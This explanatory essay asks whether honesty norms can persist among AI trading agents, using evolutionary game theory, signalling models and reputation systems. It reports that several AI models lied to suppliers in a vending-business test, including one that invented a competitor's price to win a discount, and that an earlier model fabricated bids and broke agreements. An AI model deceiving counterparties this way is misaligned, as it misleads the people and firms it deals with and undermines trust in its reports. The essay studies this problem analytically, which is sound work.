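# Can honesty norms survive among AI agents retrained by many independent developers?

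## What does it mean for a lie to invade a population of AI agents?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. It reads messages and acts on them. By the summer of 2026, companies were using such agents to negotiate supplier contracts and close deals, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). As more firms do this, the other party to a deal will more often be an agent too, built by another developer and run by another firm.

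A bicycle maker's purchasing agent might buy brake cables from several suppliers, each with its own sales agent. The sales agents report how many cables they have in stock and how many failed inspection. The purchasing agent reports how many it will need next quarter and what other suppliers have offered. Everyone plans better if these reports are true, but each agent can gain from a false one. A supplier can sell a faulty batch by hiding the defects, and a buyer can get a lower price by inventing a cheaper offer. Nobody controls all of these agents. Their developers update them separately, whenever they like, and an update can change how truthful an agent is.

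Economists illustrate the underlying problem with the used-car market, where the seller knows the car's condition and the buyer does not. Because the buyer cannot take the seller's word, even an honest seller may fail to sell a good car, or somebody has to pay an inspector. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI agents interact, uses this example and adds that agents acting for different people may have reason to deceive one another. It also notes that more capable AI will not necessarily stop bargaining from failing over private information, because these failures come from the parties' incentives rather than a lack of skill.

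Agents do lie in this way when they have the chance. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run small businesses, gave three models $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as they could. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and had asked for a discount to $1.00 without success. It then told a competing supplier that its current supplier charged $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

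Models also misremember prices, so Andon Labs needed a rule to distinguish lies from mistakes. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's written reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. More generally, it is sensible to call an agent's false report a lie if the agent had the truth available or knew it was making the report up.

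### Two parts of an honesty norm

A norm of honesty among agents has two parts. The first is truth-telling, which means an agent reports truthfully to other agents. The second is enforcement, which means it checks what its partners say and stops dealing with any it catches lying. People who care about honesty tend to do both, but software can do either without the other.

Not every norm needs enforcement. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017) studies norms among software agents that drive simulated cars. When two cars approach a junction, the rule requires one of them to give way. If one car drives on while the other stops, the first scores 1 and the second scores 0.7. If both drive on, they collide and score 0. Suppose the car that should stop ignores the rule. The other car relies on the rule and drives on, so the offender scores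 0 instead of the 0.7 it would have scored by stopping. The collision makes the offender worse off immediately, without anyone having to punish it.

Lying is different because the liar gains immediately and loses only later, if someone notices and acts. In a market with no referee, only another trader can do that. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes an earlier round of the vending test, in which Claude Opus 5 made up supplier bids and broke agreements with rival agents. It concludes that businesses should ask what an agent will do "when profit is the goal and oversight does not intervene".

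Three types of agent are enough to study the two parts separately:

- An **honest conditional cooperator** follows the whole norm. It tells the truth, checks its partners and drops the liars.
- An **unconditional truth-teller** is just as honest but never checks or excludes anyone.
- A **liar** always sends false reports.

A deviator is any agent that departs from the norm. This includes liars and also unconditional truth-tellers, which never say anything false but have stopped enforcing the norm.

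### An example game

The game below illustrates these types with invented numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. It does not come from any published study.

Two agents interact in rounds, and each sends the other a report in every round. A truthful report lowers its sender's payoff by c = 1 and raises its receiver's by b = 3. The sender's loss stands for whatever it gives up by being candid, such as the bargaining position a supplier loses when it admits to a bad batch. A lie changes neither agent's payoff. After each round, another follows with probability δ = 0.9, so the average partnership lasts 1/(1 − δ) = 10 rounds. The receiver detects a lie at the end of the round with probability q, and for now q = 1. Once an honest conditional cooperator detects a lie, it stops dealing with that partner, and both earn 0 from then on.

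When two honest agents of either type meet, each gains 3 and loses 1 every round, which leaves each with 2 a round and 20 over a partnership that lasts ten rounds on average. An honest conditional cooperator that meets a liar loses 1 in the first round, gets nothing back and leaves, so it ends with −1 and the liar with 3. An unconditional truth-teller stays and loses 1 every round while the liar gains 3, so on average they end with −10 and 30. Two liars exchange worthless reports and earn 0.

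| Earnings of the agent below, when it meets: | Honest conditional cooperator | Unconditional truth-teller | Liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest conditional cooperator | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| Unconditional truth-teller | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| Liar | 3 | 30 | 0 |

A single round of this game is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of cooperation in game theory. Lying leaves an agent 1 better off in that round whatever the partner does, yet two liars do worse than two truth-tellers. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) surveys part of the large literature on the repeated version. All three types have counterparts in that literature, namely GRIM, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever, and the strategies that always cooperate and always defect. Results about cooperation therefore carry over to honesty so long as a truthful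 report helps the receiver and leaves the sender worse off. They carry over less well when lies are hard to spot, because in the textbook game each player sees what the other did last time, while a false stock figure may never be discovered. The game here includes q to allow for that.

### What evolution has to do with software

The table shows what two agents earn when they meet. Evolutionary game theory, which describes how types spread, can help predict which type will be common in ten years. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain why animals fight or hold back, but it does not depend on genes. It requires a population with different types, a process that makes successful types more common, and an occasional new type.

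| In biology | Among AI agents |
|---|---|
| Type | An agent's policy: what it reports, what it checks and whom it deals with |
| Reproduction | Users adopt the agent, or developers copy it |
| Mutation | A developer releases an update |

Researchers were reading the theory this way before AI agents traded with one another. Morales and colleagues note that in economic settings reproduction stands for imitation, since agents tend to copy the strategies of those who seem to be doing well. Hammond and colleagues discuss how quickly users adopt and discard agents, and how quickly developers produce and replace them. Developers choose their updates, whereas biological mutations are random, and this difference has large consequences.

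*Interactive Alignment*, by the economist Sylvain Chassang (2026), describes a simulation in which the mapping from evolution to AI agents is almost literal. Language models run 100 farms, each guided by a short written constitution. The farms have to trade with one another to make beer, which they can send to humans or spend on expansion. In every round, 40 farms close and new ones replace them. Farms that have invested more in expansion have a better chance of winning the new farms, and each new farm inherits its winner's constitution. The language models then revise the constitutions in light of what happened in the round, and these revisions act as mutations.

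Chassang's norm concerns sharing with humans rather than honesty. The method carries over to honesty, but the payoffs do not, and the difference favours honesty. Beer that goes to humans does not benefit the farms, so a group that shares is no richer than one that shares nothing. In the example game, however, a group of honest agents is richer than a group of liars, because two honest agents earn 20 each when paired and two liars earn nothing.

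Chassang's point about punishment also applies here. In much of economics, punishment works by deterrence, because people foresee it and behave. The agents in the simulation do not foresee punishment. They act on the principles they inherited, and a bad principle disappears only if the agents that hold it earn less and leave fewer copies. On this view, shunning a liar makes its policy less likely to be copied but does not reform the liar.

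### Invasion and stability

The *resident* is the established type in a population, and a *mutant* is a newly introduced type. A mutant *invades* if it starts out rare and spreads because it earns more than the resident.

So a lie can turn up in a population without invading it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol lied in the vending test, the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen do so, which makes it a lying mutant in the terms above. The prices that GPT-5.5 quoted to suppliers were accurate, and GPT-6 Astra never lied in the test. Sol's earnings don't establish that an invasion has begun. It averaged $14,428 over six runs, about 50% more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the truthful Astra averaged $15,515. Sol and Astra differ in much besides honesty, so these balances cannot settle whether lying earned Sol anything.

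In the example game the types differ only in how they report and whom they shun, so the comparison is clean. Write E(X, Y) for what type X earns when it meets type Y, which is the entry in row X and column Y of the payoff table. Suppose that a small share ε of the population are mutants M, that the rest are residents R, and that agents meet at random. Then the average earnings are

resident: (1 − ε) · E(R, R) + ε · E(R, M)

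mutant: (1 − ε) · E(M, R) + ε · E(M, M)

While ε is tiny, nearly every meeting is with a resident, so M can invade if E(M, R) is larger than E(R, R). The terms multiplied by ε matter only when those two payoffs are equal.

This gives the central definition. A resident type is *evolutionarily stable* if it does strictly better than every sufficiently rare mutant. As a formula, which Morales and colleagues state for a game between two strategies, this requires for every mutant M that

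either E(R, R) > E(M, R), or E(R, R) = E(M, R) and E(R, M) > E(M, M).

A resident type has the weaker property of being *neutrally stable* if no rare mutant does better than it, though some may do equally well. The formula is the same except that the last sign becomes ≥.

A liar invades a population of unconditional truth-tellers because it earns 30 per partnership while the residents earn 20. The same liar fails to invade a population of honest conditional cooperators, where it earns only 3 per partnership and the residents earn 20. The residents are equally truthful in both populations, so the difference comes from enforcement.

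An unconditional truth-teller that enters a population of honest conditional cooperators earns 20, as they do. The second comparison is also a tie, since both types earn 20 when they meet a truth-teller. Without liars, an agent that never checks its partners earns the same as one that always does. Honest conditional cooperators are therefore neutrally stable but not evolutionarily stable.

Liars pass the stricter test. In a population of liars, an honest conditional cooperator earns −1 and an unconditional truth-teller −10, both less than the 0 that liars earn from each other. The liar is the only one of the three types that is evolutionarily stable, even though a population of liars earns the least, because stability depends only on whether newcomers can spread.

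The liar's strict stability depends on which mutants are on the list. Consider a fourth type that opens with a lie and then copies whatever its partner did last. Among liars it always lies, earns 0 as they do, and ties with them in every comparison, so including it makes the liar only neutrally stable. More generally, García and van Veelen report that no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is evolutionarily stable if every possible strategy is allowed. For AI agents, the list of possible mutants is long because it includes whatever developers are able to build.

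### Growth, drift and takeover

Stability tells us whether a rare mutant gains ground, but not how the population changes from there. The usual tool for that is the *replicator dynamics*, a rule under which a type's share grows when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ · (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of type i, fᵢ is that type's average payoff against the current mix of partners, and f̄ is the average payoff across the whole population.

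In a population of 5% liars and 95% unconditional truth-tellers, the truth-tellers earn 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 10 = 18.5 and the liars earn 0.95 × 30 = 28.5. The liars earn more than the population average of 19, so their share rises. If the other 95% are instead honest conditional cooperators, the liars earn 2.85, below the average of about 18.1, and their share falls towards zero.

When a population contains only honest conditional cooperators and unconditional truth-tellers, every agent earns 20, so the bracket is zero and the shares of the two types never change. But the equation describes an infinitely large population, in which luck averages out. In a real population, some firm picks a vendor because of its price or its interface, and the share of agents that enforce the norm rises or falls by chance. Random change among types that earn the same is called *neutral drift*.

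For finite populations the natural measure is the *fixation probability*, the chance that one mutant's descendants take over the whole population. Chassang defines it as follows. Start with a single mutant among N agents and let no further mutations occur. Let T₀ be the first moment at which no mutants are left, and T_N the first moment at which all N agents are mutants. Then the fixation probability is

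φ = Pr(T_N < T₀).

A mutant that gets the same payoff as everyone else has φ = 1/N. The whole population will eventually descend from one of its current members, and when payoffs are equal, each of the N members is equally likely to be that ancestor. An unconditional truth-teller among 99 honest conditional cooperators gets the same payoff as they do, so its policy has a 1 in 100 chance of replacing theirs entirely.

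A mutant that starts at a disadvantage is much less likely to take over than one that earns the same as the others, though in a finite population its chance is never zero. Chassang calculates this chance in the farming game for one selfish farm among farms that share and refuse to trade with those that do not. It is (2 − s)^−(N−1), where N is the population size and s is the fraction of beer that the sharing farms give to humans. If they give half, the selfish farm takes over a population of 10 with a probability of about 2.6%, compared with 10% for a mutant that earns the same as the others. In a population of 100, the selfish farm's chance is below one in 10^17, compared with 1 in 100 for the equal-earning mutant. The exact figures would differ for honesty, but the contrast should hold wherever liars earn less than the agents that shun them. In a large population, a lone liar has almost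 no chance of taking over directly, far less than an agent that has only stopped checking.

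## When do honest agents that shun liars hold out against them?

The lone liar in the example game does badly because its partners catch every lie and would otherwise have kept dealing with it for ten rounds on average. Real agents miss some lies, and many business relationships are short, so it matters how often honest agents must catch lies, and how long their relationships must last, before lying no longer benefits the liar.

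### When agents catch every lie

Two honest agents each earn b − c per round, which comes to (b − c)/(1 − δ) over a partnership of average length. A liar that meets an honest conditional cooperator collects b once and then loses its partner. It fails to invade if

(b − c)/(1 − δ) > b.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives b − c > b − δb, which simplifies to

δ > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of another round has to exceed one third. This means partnerships must last more than a round and a half on average, so fairly short relationships are enough if every lie is detected.

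This is a standard result about cooperation. The example game has the payoffs of the repeated donation game, which *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* calls the most basic model of reciprocity. The same condition follows from the payoff table for repeated play in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*.

The condition assumes that a liar earns nothing after its partner leaves. A liar that could immediately move to a stranger would earn 3 every round, so the threat of leaving deters lying only if strangers are scarce or can see the liar's record.

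Honest agents can hold out against liars more easily than they can establish themselves among them. When they already fill the population, they meet almost nobody but each other, while a few honest newcomers among liars take a loss of 1 in nearly every partnership. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) gives a formula for how large a share of the population cooperators must be to earn more than defectors, when cooperators play GRIM and everyone else always defects. With the example's payoffs, honest agents earn more than liars only if they make up more than 1/18 of the population, or about 5.6%.

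### When some lies go unnoticed

Now suppose that the receiver detects each lie with probability q. The liar keeps its partner for another round only if there is another round and the receiver missed the lie, which happens with probability δ(1 − q). It therefore earns b/(1 − δ(1 − q)) on average, and honest agents hold out if

(b − c)/(1 − δ) > b/(1 − δ(1 − q)).

Cross-multiplying gives (b − c)(1 − δ + δq) > b(1 − δ). Subtracting (b − c)(1 − δ) from both sides leaves (b − c)δq > c(1 − δ), or

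q > c(1 − δ)/(δ(b − c)).

At δ = 0.9, the honest agents need to catch only about 6% of lies. At δ = 0.5, where partnerships last two rounds on average, they need to catch half. At δ = 1/3, the limit found above, they need to catch every lie.

The 6% also follows from a simpler calculation. A single lie saves its sender 1. If the receiver notices, which happens with probability q, the liar loses the rest of the partnership. At δ = 0.9, that is nine more rounds on average at 2 each, or 18. Lying therefore loses on average when 18q is more than 1, which means q is above 1/18, or about 6%.

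This version also covers agents that lie only now and then, which are probably more common than agents that always lie. People certainly behave this way. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and Fudenberg had people play a repeated game in which their moves sometimes went wrong, and let them say beforehand which move they intended. Most messages were honest, but most participants lied at least occasionally.

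An agent that lies occasionally can also choose its lies, which makes a single figure for q misleading, because some lies gain more than others and some are harder to check. In the example, a lie that gains its sender 10 leaves the sender worse off only if the receiver catches such lies more than 56% of the time, and a lie that gains more than 18 benefits the sender even if the receiver is certain to catch it. When Opus 5.5 told a supplier in the vending test that a competitor charged $1.00, the supplier had no invoice to look at. Partners need to catch the lies that are most tempting and least visible, and a high average detection rate does not guarantee that they will.

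Partners can limit the damage by starting with small deals. *Starting small to communicate* (2020) analyses repeated communication between a sender with information and a receiver who alone knows how far their interests differ. If their interests may differ a lot, the stakes have to start low and rise over time. The model is about whether the receiver will abuse true information, so it does not directly cover lying senders, but similar reasoning applies to them because a lie told while the stakes are low gains little and puts the later, larger deals at risk.

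### False accusations

Agents that check their partners will sometimes accuse an honest one. A supplier's stock figure may have been right when the supplier sent it and wrong an hour later. Let f be the chance, in each round, that an honest conditional cooperator wrongly accuses an honest partner and leaves. Both sides of an honest pair can make this mistake, so the pair reaches another round with probability δ(1 − f)², and the condition becomes

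(b − c)/(1 − δ(1 − f)²) > b/(1 − δ(1 − q)).

The table shows the effect at δ = 0.9.

| False accusations per agent per round | Earnings of each agent in an honest pair | Share of lies that honest agents must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.00 | 5.6% |
| 1% | 16.96 | 8.5% |
| 5% | 10.65 | 20.2% |
| 10% | 7.38 | 34.1% |

In a population that catches 20% of lies and makes no false accusations, an honest agent earns 20 and a liar earns 10.71, so the liar cannot get in. If each side wrongly accuses the other 5% of the time, the honest agent's earnings fall to 10.65 and the liar can barely get in, even though the honest agents are as truthful as before and no worse at spotting lies.

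The liar has an advantage in this case partly because it never accuses anybody. A liar that made the same false accusations as the residents would earn about 9.5, too little to invade the population. An unconditional truth-teller, which also never accuses anybody, would earn about 13.8, more than the liar or the residents.

*Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) reports a similar effect for cooperation. In its model, two players start over whenever their moves differ. If they also sometimes start over by mistake, the discount factor, which corresponds to δ, shrinks by the chance of a mistake, as if the players cared less about the future. Cooperation then needs both a high discount factor and few mistakes.

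Agents could wait for a second accusation before leaving. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019) proves that, for players with records, forgiving strategies of this kind can withstand defectors when errors are rare and players live long. In the example, however, waiting widens the liar's lead. With a 5% false-accusation rate and 20% detection, a two-accusation rule raises an honest agent's earnings from 10.65 to about 16.7 and the liar's from 10.71 to about 17.6. The rule adds about 3.0 rounds to an honest partnership and only about 2.3 to the liar's stay, but each extra round is worth 2 to an honest agent and 3 to the liar. If agents caught 30% of lies, the liar would earn about 14.0 under the same rule, too little to invade.

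### A known last round

In the cases so far, no agent knows when its partnership will end. At δ = 0.9, an agent in any round can expect nine more on average, so it always has future rounds to lose.

Suppose instead that both agents know they will deal exactly ten times and that they catch every lie. An honest pair earns 20 each. A mutant that tells the truth for nine rounds and lies in the tenth earns 9 × 2 + 3 = 21, and it loses nothing when its partner refuses to deal with it again, so it invades. Once everyone lies in round ten, each agent earns 18, and a new mutant that lies from round nine onwards earns 8 × 2 + 3 = 19 before its partner leaves. The next mutant starts lying in round eight, and so on. Each newcomer earns 1 more than the residents, and the process ends with everyone lying from the first round and earning 0.

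Better detection doesn't help, because the unravelling starts in a round after which agents have nothing to lose. It can happen even if no agent foresees it, as long as a series of mutants arises, each of which starts lying a little earlier than the one before.

Single encounters have the same problem as last rounds. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, consider a salesperson who wants to sell a product whatever its quality, and a customer who wants it only if it is good. The product is more likely to be bad than good. If they meet only once, then in every equilibrium the customer learns nothing from the sales talk and doesn't buy, even when the product is good. Fixed-term supply contracts, short trials and announced retirement dates for agents all create last rounds of this kind, so a contract that either side may renew is safer.

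### Must an honest signal be expensive?

In the arithmetic so far, lying counts as a failure to cooperate. Biologists have studied honesty more directly, because animals also send signals to others whose interests differ from their own. For a long time, their main theory gave little reason to expect honesty when signals are easy to send.

The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that signals such as the peacock's tail are reliable because they handicap the animal that sends them. Grafen's *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (1990) gave this *handicap principle* a mathematical form. In Grafen's model, males differ in a quality that females care about but cannot see. Each male chooses how much to advertise, and females guess his quality from that. Females gain by guessing correctly, and males gain when females rate them highly. Grafen proved that if such a system is evolutionarily stable and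 better males advertise more, then the signals are honest, they harm the males that send them, and they harm worse males more relative to what they gain. If extra advertising did no harm, every male would do more of it and females would have no reason to pay attention.

By this standard, messages between software agents look too cheap to trust. It costs a sales agent a fraction of a cent to write that a batch passed inspection, whether or not it did. If Grafen's result applied to all signals, honest agents with conflicting interests would need an expensive way to prove their honesty, such as a large deposit.

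Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that this conclusion is too strong. In their simplest example, a signal has no cost for anyone who claims no more than their true quality and is fatal for anyone who claims more, so everyone tells the truth at no cost. They then proved that the cost of exaggerating need not be so extreme. Honest signals can have an arbitrarily small cost, provided that the cost rises steeply enough once a signaller exaggerates. The cost of deviating from the truth keeps signals honest, and nobody in an honest population incurs it.

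The example game works the same way. Honest agents do bear a cost, c, but that cost gives them a reason to lie. They stay honest because a liar loses its future deals, and no agent suffers that loss while all are honest.

### Who imposes the cost of lying

In Grafen's model, the cost comes from producing the signal. Lachmann and colleagues point out that receivers can impose it instead, and give sparrows as an example. Male sparrows have black bibs that indicate how well they fight. A bib takes almost no resources to grow, but other sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their strength. They can do this because fighting ability is easy to check, if necessary by starting a fight. A peahen can't check a peacock's genes this way, because their quality shows only later, in the offspring.

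Lachmann and colleagues therefore expect signals that burden the sender little to work where interests coincide or where receivers can verify the claim. They expect signals that burden the sender heavily in single encounters, for unverifiable claims, and where a lie gains more than the punishment takes away. Each of these last three cases matches a way the example game's condition can fail: δ is too low, q is too low, or the lie is worth too much.

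They also foresaw the problem of false accusations. When punishment comes from receivers, it depends on what they think the signaller said. If sparrows often misread each other's bibs, they will have harmful fights even when every bib is honest.

However, receivers punish only the lies that hurt them. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a dealer selling a car that gets 20 miles per gallon. A buyer who was told 30 will be angry, but one who was told 10 will not, although both figures are off by 10. Enforcement by receivers therefore would not stop two agents from telling each other convenient falsehoods at somebody else's expense.

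The punishment also has to be severe enough. Clark and Kimbrough (2017), in *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, modelled a society based on research on social insects, with three castes that differ in aggressiveness. Individuals punish only for their own benefit. Severe punishment eventually eliminated deception, but deception persisted when punishment was somewhat milder. These agents fight rather than trade, so the thresholds do not carry over to trading agents. Still, losing one customer among thousands may be a mild punishment for a large supplier.

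Lachmann and colleagues did not formally explain why punishing liars is itself evolutionarily stable. In the example game, leaving a known liar is easy to explain, because a receiver that stays loses 1 per round. It is harder to explain why an agent should keep checking partners that never lie.

### Where the costly-signal debate stands

Honest signals can be free in more than one model. *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?* (1997) had already shown that free signals of fighting ability can be evolutionarily stable. In *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, Bergstrom and Lachmann found free honest signals in a standard model of begging between relatives.

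Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2026), in *A general signalling theory*, want biologists to abandon the handicap principle. They argue that Grafen misread his own model, in which signals are honest because a low-quality male loses more than he gains by exaggerating. They also object to saying that costs, even the costs of lying, keep signals honest, because a cost matters only in relation to a benefit. They say instead that signals are honest when high-quality and low-quality signallers face different *trade-offs* between what they gain by signalling and what they put at risk.

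*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* reports an experiment that tested the two ideas against each other with human participants. According to Számadó and colleagues, people signalled honestly whenever the two kinds of signaller faced different trade-offs, whether the honest signal was costly, free or profitable to send.

Lachmann and colleagues and Számadó and colleagues disagree over terms, but both explain honesty by what happens to a signaller that departs from the truth. For AI agents, this agreement matters more than the dispute. Both accounts place the explanation in the consequences of lying, so text being easy to produce does not in itself prevent honesty. But a supplier with a good batch and one with a bad batch can write the same sentence equally easily, so the difference between them has to come from what happens afterwards.

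Számadó and colleagues also predict more deception when the deceiver faces no later consequences, as in the last round of a game. They expect animals with little chance of survival to put more into sexual signals, because these animals have no future to protect and so no longer face the trade-off that enforces honesty. Many studies support this, though not all.

### Repeat partners

Models of repeated signalling come closest to the situation of two trading agents. In *Cheap talk when interests conflict*, Silk, Kaldor and Boyd (2000) showed that honest signals that take little effort or risk to send can evolve between individuals whose interests conflict and who gain nothing from coordinating, as long as they interact repeatedly. They also describe how female rhesus macaques use such calls to ease their dealings when their interests conflict.

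Rich and Zollman (2015) point out in *Honesty through repeated interactions* that, besides repetition, the model assumes the receiver learns afterwards whether the signal was true. This corresponds to q = 1, and the argument weakens as lies become harder to discover.

Rich and Zollman asked whether repeated interaction can keep signals honest even if the receiver never discovers a lie. They used the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which a chick is sometimes needy and sometimes healthy and can beg its parent for food. The parent wants to feed the chick only when it is needy, but the chick wants food either way. The parent never finds out whether the chick was needy, though it does see how often the chick begs.

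Suppose the chick is needy three days in ten, and the parent ignores any chick that begs more often than that. The chick's requests are now limited, and food is worth more to it when it is needy, so it does best to beg on exactly those days. Its begging is then honest even if begging takes no effort and the parent never checks a request.

A purchasing agent could treat excuses this way. It may not be able to tell whether a supplier's shipment is really stuck in port, but it can count how often the supplier asks for more time.

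To use this method, the receiver must recognise its partner, see enough of its signals to estimate how often it sends them, and know how often an honest partner would send them. Counting is unreliable over short periods. Suppose honest suppliers have genuine trouble with one order in ten, while dishonest ones claim trouble with three in ten. A buyer that drops every supplier with three or more claims in ten orders will drop about 62% of the dishonest ones and 7% of the honest ones. If a dock strike then triples the rate of genuine trouble, the buyer will drop about 62% of the honest ones.

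Evidence from animals is mixed. Rich and Zollman cite experiments in which some rodents and primates took account of how often an individual had given alarm calls, though not every species tested did. They also cite a clear failure, in which cuckoo chicks in reed warblers' nests beg more often than the warblers' own chicks and the parents feed them anyway.

Rich and Zollman's model also has equilibria in which the chick begs on some healthy days and the parent tolerates it. The same rule can therefore support a partly honest population, depending on how much begging the parent allows.

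### Would a victim really stop listening?

All of these arrangements rely on the receiver carrying out its threat. Kivinen and Kuzmics doubt that it will if the two sides can talk things over.

In one sales example, suppose that two products in three are bad. The customer scores 1 for each correct decision, and the salesperson scores 1 for each sale. If the salesperson is truthful and the customer believes every claim, the customer averages 1 and the salesperson 1/3. If the customer stops listening and never buys, the customer averages 2/3 and the salesperson 0. When the same two people meet repeatedly and care enough about the future, the customer can keep the salesperson honest just by threatening to stop listening for good.

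But once the salesperson has lied, carrying out the threat makes both of them worse off than starting again. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that if partners can renegotiate in this way, the customer cannot get close to the full benefit of honest advice. In this example, the customer's average stays below 5/6 in every efficient outcome that survives renegotiation. Honesty can survive, but the customer has to give up some benefit to sustain it, for instance by sometimes buying a product that the salesperson has truthfully called bad.

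This matters more for AI agents that are easier to persuade. An agent with a fixed rule against dealing with known liars won't renegotiate, but one that decides case by case may accept an apology, and in the example game it would often have good reason to. A receiver that gives a liar a second chance loses 1 if the liar lies again and gains 20 on average if the liar has reformed, so it is better off forgiving whenever the chance of reform is above 1 in 21. If every receiver forgives on those terms, a liar loses very little when caught, and lying becomes worthwhile again.

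## Can reputation protect honesty when partners rarely meet twice?

A purchasing agent that buys cables each morning from the cheapest supplier may never buy from the same one twice, so a supplier that hides a bad batch risks little future business with that agent. Other buyers can still punish the supplier if they hear about the lie. This is *indirect reciprocity*, in which an agent decides how to treat a partner based on how that partner treated others.

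To add reputation to the example game, suppose each agent meets a new partner every round, and a public record lists every agent caught lying. Honest agents refuse to deal with anyone on the list. δ is now the chance that an agent is still trading in the next round, rather than the chance that it meets the same partner again. The formulas for repeat partners then apply unchanged, so at δ = 0.9 honest agents again hold out if they catch and report more than about 6% of lies.

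That figure is low because one entry on the list excludes a liar for good. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta (2013), in *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model*, studied reputations that depend only on an agent's latest action, so a cheat loses roughly one benefit before it can restore its reputation. An honest population then resists agents that cheat a little only if b times the chance of discovery exceeds c. With the example's payoffs, observers must discover a third of all cheating. This requirement rises as cheating spreads, and under four of the eight norms tested it reaches two thirds once everyone cheats half the time. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta mention the Yámana of Patagonia, who shared food by default and shunned those who did not, but reportedly cheated when their prey was easy to hide.

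### Records that count punishment as an offence

The list in the example contains only lies, but many real records are cruder. A supplier's rate of refused orders rises whether it turns away honest buyers or known liars. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* works out how much cooperation such records can support.

In the model, agents meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma and can't refuse to play. Each agent has a record, a number that starts at 0 and rises by 1 whenever the agent defects, whoever the partner was. Errors occasionally raise the record of an agent that cooperated. When two agents meet, each sees only the other's record. Under the strategy *GrimK*, an agent cooperates if both records are below a threshold K, and otherwise defects. Under Grim5, for example, an agent stays in good standing until its record reaches 5, then loses that standing for life. The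 threshold has to allow for some errors, because they eventually raise every long-lived agent's record by a few points. But if it is too high, agents with clean records could defect safely for a long time.

Set the payoffs so that mutual cooperation earns 1 and mutual defection earns 0. Let g be the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator, and l the loss from cooperating with a defector. If agents live long and errors are rare, GrimK can support cooperation when

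g < l/(1 + l)

and cannot when g is larger.

This condition follows from two limits on μ, the share of agents in good standing. Good standing is worth more when there are more good partners to trade with, and an agent with a clean record refrains from cheating only if μ > g. The upper limit applies when an agent one mark short of the threshold meets a partner in bad standing. GrimK requires the agent to defect, which would give it the last mark. If it cooperates instead, it loses l but can expect μ/(1 − μ) further rounds of mutual cooperation, worth 1 each, before it meets another bad partner. It therefore punishes only if l > μ/(1 − μ), or equivalently μ < l/(1 + l). Both limits can hold only if g < l/(1 + l).

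In the example game, an agent gains 1 by lying and loses 1 by being honest with a liar. Dividing both by the 2 that honest partners earn gives g = l = 1/2. Then l/(1 + l) is 1/3, so the condition fails. No other strategy based on such records gives agents a strict reason to cooperate either. An agent gains the same amount by lying whatever its partner does, and the lie adds the same mark to its record. If honesty is worthwhile with a good partner, it is therefore just as worthwhile with a bad one, so no agent has a reason to punish.

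The outcome changes if candour with a liar harms an honest agent more, for instance because the liar exploits what it learns. If an honest agent loses 5 to a liar instead of 1, l rises to 2.5. The condition then holds, and up to 71% of agents can be in good standing.

AI agents that can refuse to deal with a partner may avoid the problem. If the record includes lies but not refusals, an agent can shun a liar without hurting its own record. The problem returns if the liar can retaliate with a bad review.

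### How GrimK resists mutants

When GrimK works, the move it prescribes is strictly better than the alternative in every meeting. An agent that cooperates with everybody earns less than the residents, because it keeps losing l to the agents in bad standing that GrimK populations always contain. In the basic example game, by contrast, unconditional truth-tellers earn the same as honest conditional cooperators. The drawback of GrimK's protection is that many agents are in bad standing at any time, at least 29% when l = 2.5.

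The paper also proves that some of these equilibria withstand a small group of mutants with a different threshold. The population settles close to where it was, and following the original GrimK is still strictly best. In one simulation, 5% of a Grim5 population played Grim1 instead, defecting as soon as either side had one mark. At first the mutants earned more than the residents, who kept cooperating with them until they had five marks. After that the residents defected against them, and the mutants died out. A developer that had updated its agents to play Grim1 and judged the change by early earnings would have kept it.

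Agents' initial records can also affect how many end up in good standing. In a Grim2 population, about 99% did when all began with clean records, but only about 65% did when all began with bad ones. A faulty update to a widely used agent could conceivably have a similar lasting effect by damaging many records at once.

Public reputations may also fail to protect a minority of honest agents. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) modelled two groups of unequal size. If the larger group defected, the smaller one could not sustain cooperation even among its own members, but a defecting minority did not have this effect on the majority. When each agent learned separately by trial and error, cooperation fell on average and, where its benefits were low, also required some cooperative agents at the start.

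### When agents disagree about who lied

A public record shows every agent the same reputation score, but without one, each agent relies on what it has seen or heard. Suppose a purchasing agent catches a supplier lying and refuses its next offer. A second buyer, which has had only good dealings with that supplier, sees the refusal and thinks worse of the first buyer.

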